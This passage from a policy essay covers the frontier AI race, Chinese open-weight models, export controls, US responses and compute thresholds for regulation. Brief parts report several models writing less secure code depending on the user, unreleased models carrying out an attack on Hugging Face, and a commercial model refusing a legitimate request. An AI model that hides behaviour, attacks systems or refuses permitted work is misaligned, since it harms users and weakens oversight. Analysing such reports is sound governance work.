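Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model's capabilities. The chokepoint therefore depends on how far ahead the leading companies can stay and whether the companies behind them keep publishing weights. The first argument that the leaders will stay ahead is financial.

### Training runs and chips

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of chips and energy for the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. It put the cost of training GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about $40 million, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. At the same rate of growth, a leading run in March 2026 would have cost about $550 million. Companies now disclose too little to check this directly. But if xAI paid as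 much per operation for Grok 4 as DeepSeek did to pre-train V3, Epoch AI's central estimate of Grok 4's compute implies a cost of about $800 million. The compute estimate is speculative, so this only weakly supports the projection.

A company also needs access to the chips, and buying them costs far more than using them for one run. Cottier and colleagues put the price of the hardware that trained GPT-4 at $800 million, 20 times the cost of the run. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth $7 billion by March 2025. They found that the cost of leading systems was doubling every year, which would take it above $20 billion by the end of 2026. About 75% of the computing power in their sample was in the United States and 15% in China, though the sample covered only a fraction of the world's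 systems.

Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese founders say their country is roughly two years behind the United States in computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese laboratories as now managing the shortage, partly by using engineers' time to adapt models to domestic chips.

A two-year shortage of compute does not mean a two-year lag in capability, because better methods make up for some of it. If training compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, a follower with equally good methods that is T years behind in compute has a capability lag of

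T × ln G / (ln G + ln a) years.

G is about 5 under Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's assumptions about a leader's chips and spending. If T is 2 and a is between 3 and 10, the lag is 10 to 14 months. The best Chinese models have mostly been only three to eight months behind. Their developers may have copied a lot, used their chips unusually well, or exaggerated their chip shortage.

Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, was also surprised by how small an advantage the leaders' resources had given them. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) described research compute, purchased data and user data as "providing relatively fine margins". He suggested that performance may rise only with the logarithm of compute, so a company with ten times as much compute would get a modest improvement.

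### Experiments, customers and data

Final training runs are a small part of what leading companies spend on computing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, many of which presumably failed. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip most of the others, so a large research budget helps a leader find new capabilities more than it stops followers from reproducing existing ones.

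Frontier developers buy their next round of chips with money from customers and investors. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since the general release of its programming agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. That would pay for around 100 training runs at the price estimated above for Grok 4.

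Companies that publish weights earn much less from their users, but they don't need to own the chips that serve those users. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March. A shortage of chips in China therefore does little to stop people elsewhere from using Chinese models.

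Usage also produces private data. When a programmer rejects an agent's work or asks it to try again, the developer can learn which long tasks its model fails at, if its privacy terms allow that. Lambert thinks the leading American laboratories have a better idea of which capabilities matter in practice. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though K3 may have scored higher on the tests they chose. They partly credited the products Anthropic had built around the model. Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding, where anyone can use public code and automatic checks. Private data probably helps most with work that no program can check.

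### AI systems that speed up their owners' research

A leading developer's models could eventually matter more than its money or data if they help it build better models, which then help it even more. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentage.

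The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

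Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the factor fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

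Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes that knowing its methods would help its rivals, so its lead depends partly on secrecy.

Anthropic's public statements were also more reassuring than its private ones. In August it said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the speedup just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that it had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low,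 but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve by a factor of

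2 + c/m

faster than before, where c and m are the earlier contributions of compute and methods. If the contributions were equal, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research output depends equally on labour and experiment compute, so that it grows with the square root of each. Tripling output with the same chips then takes nine times as much labour. She allows for uncertainty with a range of four to nine, then raises the figure to about ten because the easiest ideas go first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

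### Could a lead compound?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, AI does all the research labour, and the amount of labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Let each doubling of accumulated research multiply efficiency by 2^r. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's model, progress keeps accelerating only if r exceeds 2, so that each doubling of accumulated research more than quadruples efficiency. If experiments needed no extra chips, r would only have to exceed 1. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details on bottlenecks would be among the best evidence on this, but Anthropic redacted them.

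Current models are also weak at some parts of AI research. METR found that they could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported further rapid gains by public models. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. If people still have to choose which ideas are worth pursuing, their judgement will limit how far the gains from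 automating AI research can compound.

A shortage of chips would hold a company back more if AI did the research instead of people. In Cotra's model, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips and the same human staff produces about a third as much research. If AI does the labour, the company produces only a tenth as much, because the AI runs on the same scarce chips.

How much the lead grows also depends on how much followers speed up. Suppose a follower is four months behind when everyone is moving at the old pace. This is its lag a year later:

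| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Follower's lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 4 months |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 16 months |
| Doubled | 1.5 times as fast | 7 months |
| Doubled | Doubled | 2 months |

The acceleration METR measured began around October 2025. If followers had kept their old pace, open-weight models should now be more than a year behind, but the best ones are still only months behind. So followers have probably sped up too. They can write code and run experiments with AI, including models the leaders sell and models whose weights other followers publish.

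Another explanation is that measurements of public models may miss some of the growth in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's internal models are included.

### Models the leaders have not released

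*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The accounts are anonymous, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

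Some unreleased models are only modest advances. In August, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic was using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data, so even a modest internal advantage could help it build the next model.

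Companies can also release a model but hold back its most dangerous abilities. In September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but initially give only trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities. It said the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

Lags measured on public models therefore understate the leaders' advantage by an amount that outsiders don't know. Keeping a model private may also slow followers down, because they can't train on its outputs, but it doesn't stop them from finding the same capability independently. The leader's own use of a private model can still be dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

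### Will followers keep publishing weights?

Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models, and their government has good reasons to let them. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights partly offset the shortage of chips, give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for, and take advantage of the United States' lack of legal tools to regulate published weights. In July, Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026) cautions against treating that line as settled policy in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech.

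Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which companies freely publish basic models, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

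On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The exemption favours closed models, since a Chinese company could still sell foreigners access to them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from open weights, while The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) calls it a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models. Beijing has not done so so far, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, almost three weeks after the draft.

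Commercial pressure could close the models without any government order. ASPI Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some Chinese laboratories have begun keeping their newest weights private, and cites an argument in ChinaTalk that they won't be able to afford to give away models that are expensive to train. Lambert adds that users adopt only the most successful open models, and expects many small and mid-sized developers to move into niches or find another business.

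American companies have had mixed incentives too. Meta led open-weight development until 2024, but *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a judgement that its newer model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Amazon, by contrast, released Ergo's weights on December 1. Nvidia also publishes models, and in August Microsoft (2026) hosted an open letter urging the United States to build a strong open-weight ecosystem. All three sell chips or cloud computing and can profit when other people run free models, so they may keep publishing after firms that depend on selling access have stopped. American open models still trailed Chinese ones in coding and agentic work in August, according to Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Ergo was about six months behind the leaders.

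A single publisher is enough to spread a capability. If five companies each had an independent 30% chance of publishing an equivalent model, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. A Chinese ban on publishing would lower that chance by stopping several of the most capable publishers at once. The remaining publishers would probably be further behind, at least at first.

### How stable is the leading group?

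Lambert counted four substantial providers of closed models in February 2026. Moonshot, Amazon, Z.ai and DeepSeek have since released open-weight models that trailed the leaders by two to eight months in various tests. That makes at least eight companies, still a small group, but three of them are Chinese and four publish weights.

The ranking of the leading developers has also changed. In Cloutier and colleagues' account, OpenAI led the early period of scaling, then competed with Google for first place in reasoning. Anthropic never seriously competed for the top of the reasoning leaderboards, but it began the era of AI agents with Claude Opus 4.5. Meta's Llama 4 failed to keep up with DeepSeek even though Meta had far more money, which suggests that a large budget lets a company compete but doesn't guarantee that it stays near the front.

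New companies can still enter. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that by July 2026, independent evaluators ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third among model families on several composite benchmarks, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But all three had wealthy backers. Elon Musk founded xAI, a hedge fund created DeepSeek, and Alibaba has invested in Moonshot. Their success is good evidence that incumbents cannot keep out a well-funded rival, but little evidence about whether a small company could succeed.

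### The frontier and any one capability

Frontier AI development will probably stay with about ten companies or fewer for the next few years, because the cost of entry is rising and AI-assisted research is likely to help whoever has the most chips. It is harder to predict which companies they will be. A leader could pull far ahead if its research speeds up much more than its rivals', but there is no public evidence yet that this is happening.

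The same forces protect any particular capability much less. As chips and methods improve, a company with $10 million could probably afford to train a model about two to three years after an equivalent one first cost $1 billion. If a developer behind the leaders publishes the weights of an equivalent model, the company can have one within months and pay only to run it. The spread of a capability therefore depends more on whether a few developers publish their weights than on how much the leaders spend.

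Faster research at the leading companies could also lengthen the period in which only they have a dangerous capability, without giving regulators more time before it spreads. Suppose a leader reaches the capability six months sooner than it otherwise would, while followers reach it on the original date. The leader has sole possession for six months longer, but regulators have six months less to prepare for the capability's first appearance.

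## What can a government do about capable models built abroad?

Regulators in Sacramento, Washington or Brussels can still affect what happens to Chinese open-weight models, but their power varies with whom they try to regulate.

### Where jurisdiction ends

A foreign developer is easiest to regulate if it does business locally. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, sells cloud services in the United States and Europe, so regulators there could fine it or restrict that business. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But several leading Chinese models have been below the thresholds in both the AI Act and SB 53.

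The AI Act formally covers a developer that uploads its weights but has no local office, customers or assets, because the act's recitals treat direct download as a way of placing a model on the market. The Commission could fine the developer and demand that it withdraw the model, but there would be nothing in Europe to seize, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to collect the fine. An American court would first have to decide whether it had jurisdiction over the company. That usually requires a deliberate tie to the place, such as selling to people there, and publishing a file for the whole world may not be enough.

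The company that hosts a Chinese model is often American. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute (2026), names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms that can offer such models. A government could order hosts on its territory to stop offering them, or to run only models that had passed a test. This would affect anyone who needs a host, but someone with enough chips could download a model's files from a foreign site and run it privately.

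A government can regulate domestic users of foreign models if officials can find them. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so regulators had no sale to inspect. A private person running a model at home is even harder to detect.

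American officials also have weaker legal tools than implied by some news reports, which described the Commerce Department's Entity List as a way to block American access to Chinese models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) points out that a listing restricts exports to a company but does not stop Americans from downloading its published models. For example, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face, an American company, openly used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

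The president's emergency economic powers have a similar gap. The statute exempts informational materials, and Stout notes that courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could pass a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law largely because of the data TikTok could collect on Americans. That reasoning applies much better to a chatbot hosted in China than to a model file on an American server, which need not send any data to China.

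### What China requires of its developers

The Chinese government has direct authority over these companies, but it has used it mainly to control content. Its 2023 interim measures require generative AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. They therefore constrain DeepSeek's chatbot in China much more than copies of its model weights abroad.

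In 2026 Chinese officials began to consider limiting overseas access to the country's AI models. The tiered system that Cheung and Wang expect resembles one that Chinese legal experts proposed at a roundtable in May, and the proposal appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the ministry's meetings with developers, reports that any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak proprietary AI technology.

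The draft export catalogue of October 16 would go further by prohibiting the export of technology for generating malicious code and restricting the export of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It is unclear whether those categories would include a general-purpose model that can do both. GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate for these controls, but its weights were already public. The commerce ministry presented the draft as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

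On October 22 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Officials could demand a safety test at registration, though registration itself is not one. So far they seem content to let companies release the weights.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

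Within four days of Kimi K3's release on July 16, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, all short of a ban. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that an outright ban on downloadable weights might be nearly impossible to enforce.

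On July 22, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Hours later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations. Both of Kratsios's accusations were about how Moonshot had built the model, so neither would have applied to an equally dangerous model that a Chinese company had built with legal chips and its own data.

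The industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to deal with unlawful distillation through narrower laws. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and the list had more than 270 names when Microsoft closed it.

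Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In his July 27 reply, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight AI and proposed controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

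In an order dated July 24, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but it excludes national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions (Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026)). The department did not publish the order until October 20. China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory the same day, and also condemned new American sanctions on five Chinese companies. Those sanctions concerned trade secrets that a former Google engineer had stolen, not open weights (*Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026)).

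On November 20 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee, published a report on why American companies use Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). The investigation had begun in April, before K3 existed. The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, an inventory of the AI models inside products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

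The recommendations are not binding. The clearest decision, despite the talk of bans, concerned only the civilian government's own use of one company's products. American businesses could still use Chinese models, and people in other countries were unaffected.

### Who would a ban on business use stop?

Amodei objects to a ban because it would bind legitimate American businesses, and criminals and hostile governments are unlikely to be among them. Attackers would keep using a cheap model that companies obeying the ban had to give up. The most dangerous model might also be one that a government trained in secret and never published.

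A case in the House report supports this. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, using, according to public reports, a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule on what DoorDash may install would not have prevented the attack. Opponents of unrestricted release can fairly point to this case, since nobody can now recall the models involved. But the use of a model does not show that the attack would have failed without one, or that the attacker needed private access to the weights.

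The chairs also fear that a Chinese model could contain hidden behaviour, and that businesses will come to depend on developers who answer to Beijing. They cite Huawei as a precedent. A House committee warned about its network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

Chinese models are widely used. IANS reports that a modified Qwen model helps Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system would take six months.

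Removing Chinese models that American companies already use would be expensive, but it would differ greatly from removing Huawei's telephone equipment. The companies run the models on American servers, so Beijing cannot switch them off or easily collect the data passing through them. A business that already has a copy depends on China only for new versions. Models are worse than Huawei's hardware in that they are harder to trace, because someone can modify and rename one and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

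Hidden behaviour is a better reason for restrictions. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary, several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. That risk matters much more for a power company than for a food delivery app, so the chairs' narrower proposal for sensitive infrastructure is easier to defend than a general ban. Neither measure would do much to stop an outside attacker.

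### Dependence on a few suppliers

Restricting open weights would also leave more people dependent on a few closed-model companies. The signers of the July letter warned that these companies could become "single points of failure". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential technology that they can't inspect or adapt. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Qwen and 140,000 of Llama.

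The June order on Fable and Mythos, which cut off even American customers, is good evidence for this worry. An organisation with downloaded model weights would have kept working throughout. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that officials could also use safety powers to punish companies that displease them.

The security argument is more mixed. With the weights, researchers can run experiments that a company might not allow through its interface, and defenders can analyse an attack without sending confidential logs to anyone. But the signers argue from the history of open-source software, where a programmer who finds a flaw can read the code and fix it, and nobody can read a model's weights that way.

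How much defenders gain also depends on the type of danger. A software company can sometimes fix a vulnerability within hours. Amodei offers biology as a counterexample, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while vaccines and other defences took years. The signers accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their case for openness is therefore stronger for hacking than for pandemics, and stronger for a model whose abilities are already common than for the first with a new and dangerous skill.

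A government can reduce dependence on foreign models without allowing every domestic release. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on safety and on preventing distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies could then plan around American models instead of waiting for occasional releases. The proposal's weakness is that a laboratory could decline the exemption and publish nothing.

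### Do strict rules push people to unregulated models?

If rules make domestic models worse or more expensive, some users will switch to foreign ones. Let b be the share of harm that a rule on closed models would prevent if there were no alternative. If a fraction d of the blocked users switch to an open-weight model, and can do a fraction q of the original harm with it, the rule reduces harm by

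b(1 − dq).

Suppose the rule blocks 90% of harmful users (b = 90%) and half of them switch to an open-weight model. If that model lets them do 60% as much harm, the rule still prevents 63% of the total harm. Once the open-weight model matches the closed models, the rule prevents only 45%, and if every blocked user also switches, it prevents none. Determined attackers are probably the most willing to switch, so strict safeguards on closed models protect best while open-weight models lag behind.

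There is little evidence so far that safety laws have had this effect on businesses. The House investigation found that companies chose Chinese models for their cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance. This is unsurprising, because a law such as SB 53 mostly requires reports from developers and changes very little for their customers.

Safeguards and access limits differ because customers notice them immediately. Hugging Face, for example, had a legitimate use and switched to GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help. The Stimson Center predicts that the June order will lead other countries to choose Chinese AI, because Washington showed that it could cut them off at will. This prediction is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurement.

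Rules could also discourage American developers from publishing weights, leaving Chinese developers to supply open models. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to thresholds beyond which an open-weight developer faces uncertain liability for what others do with its model. It also notes that Meta cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested it might withhold its best models. Meta had commercial reasons to withhold them too, so the example doesn't show how much the rules mattered. A better test would compare European and American companies' choices among similarly priced models before and after the Commission began enforcing its rules in August 2026.

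### Testing every capable model

Mandatory testing is the proposal closest to common ground. Amodei would require models from every country to be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. AI Frontiers opposes precautionary limits but accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented release decision.

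There is less agreement on what should happen after a worrying result. The AI Frontiers essay would allow restrictions only when the evidence reaches a minimum level of confidence and less burdensome measures would not be enough. That standard is reasonable for most products, but releasing a model's weights is irreversible. This justifies holding a model back while testers finish their work, but not indefinitely because of a vague suspicion.

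A government acting alone can download a foreign model and test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and it can tell hosts, contractors and infrastructure operators to wait for the results. But it can test the model this way only after the weights are public. Testing before publication requires cooperation from the developer or its government.

As Amodei acknowledges, effective testing would have to be global and include China. Governments would have to agree on the tests, which results should stop a release, and who could stop it. China could add a test to its new registration process. The US government would need comparable authority over American publishers such as Nvidia and Amazon. Other countries would have to join, or developers there could publish untested models.

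Such an agreement would at least be easier to check than a limit on development. If a country allowed the release of a dangerous open-weight model, anyone could download it and test it. The agreement would not restrict models that governments kept secret.

The US and Chinese governments share some interests. Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. But both governments want hacking tools, and sharing the hardest tests could reveal what they know. Biology looks more promising because a pandemic would threaten both countries, and Amodei thinks limited cooperation on it may be possible. He was also among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a separate letter on July 28 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development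 (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*).

The United States has begun talks with China on AI. After a summit in September, it announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. A month later, China's commerce ministry cited that dialogue when it protested against the DeepSeek order (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)), so the dialogue will have to continue despite the trade dispute. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. As Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account included a call for AI to remain under human control. A testing agreement would have to specify which models to test and who could stop their release, and neither leader's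 public account covered those points.

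## Should legal thresholds follow the frontier or mark a fixed level of danger?

A testing agreement or a law on frontier developers has to specify which models it covers. A frontier-relative threshold moves with the best models and covers only those close to the current leader. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. A fixed-hazard threshold stays at a constant level of dangerous capability. It might cover every model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, regardless of who built it or how many other models can do the same.

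The American threshold of 10^26 operations is a fixed amount of compute, so it neither follows the frontier nor marks a fixed level of danger. As the largest training runs grow, it gradually covers models that are far behind the frontier. Better methods also reduce the compute that a given danger requires, until developers can build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

### A worked example

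Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^27 operations and this record grows fourfold every year. A relative threshold set at a tenth of the record would today equal a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose also that a model currently needs 3×10^26 operations of training to acquire a certain dangerous capability, and that better methods cut this requirement to a third of its previous level each year.

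| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 10^27 | 4×10^27 | 1.6×10^28 | 6.4×10^28 |
| Relative line | 10^26 | 4×10^26 | 1.6×10^27 | 6.4×10^27 |
| Fixed compute line | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Compute the capability needs | 3×10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
| Does the relative line catch every new model with the capability? | Yes | No | No | No |
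| Does the fixed compute line? | Yes | Only just | No | No |
| Does a fixed-hazard line? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tests work |

Let H be the compute the capability needs today, T the line today, a the yearly gain in efficiency and g the yearly growth in the line. Developers can first build the capability below the line after

t = ln(H/T) / ln(a·g) years.

For the relative line, g is 4 and t is 0.44, so it starts missing models after about five months. The fixed compute line doesn't move, so g is 1 and it starts missing models after exactly a year. These figures assume that a is 3, which is towards the low end of the estimates. If a is 10, the relative line starts missing models in less than four months and the fixed one in less than six.

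Both thresholds continue to cover large models that have the capability, but they miss cheap ones. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a training run of 3×10^26 operations would cost about $480 million, while the run needed for the same capability three years later would cost $18 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The thresholds therefore begin to miss models with the capability just as many more organisations become able to afford them.

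A lower starting threshold works for longer, but the gain is much smaller if the threshold is relative. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the European figure, would cover every new model with the capability for 3.1 years, while a relative threshold at a hundredth of the record would do so for only 1.4 years.

### How many models would each rule cover?

Fixed compute lines cover more models every year. Epoch AI found that developers had trained only two models with more than 10^23 operations in 2020, but released over 40 of that size in 2023. An extrapolation made in 2025 gives these forecasts:

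| Rule | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 operations | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 models a year | 6–35 |

The number of models covered by the relative rule stays roughly level because the threshold rises with the models' training compute. If about eight companies are near the frontier, each would have around two covered models a year. Epoch AI separately projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warns that this could make that threshold hard to administer. Both forecasts depend on past trends in investment and concentration continuing, and selection effects in the underlying database could bias the first.

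The forecasts are hard to check against 2026 because the leading companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to find large models indirectly. To identify models above 10^25 FLOP from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have used that much compute, such as the original GPT-4. This was a sensible way to list candidates when scoring that well took a very large training run. In 2026 it would also pick out DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which are below the threshold. A rising number of strong models therefore doesn't confirm that the number of very large training runs is rising as predicted.

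### Is compute good enough to decide whom to examine?

Some critics object to compute thresholds of any kind. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and points out that neither the American nor the European authorities justified their numbers. Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

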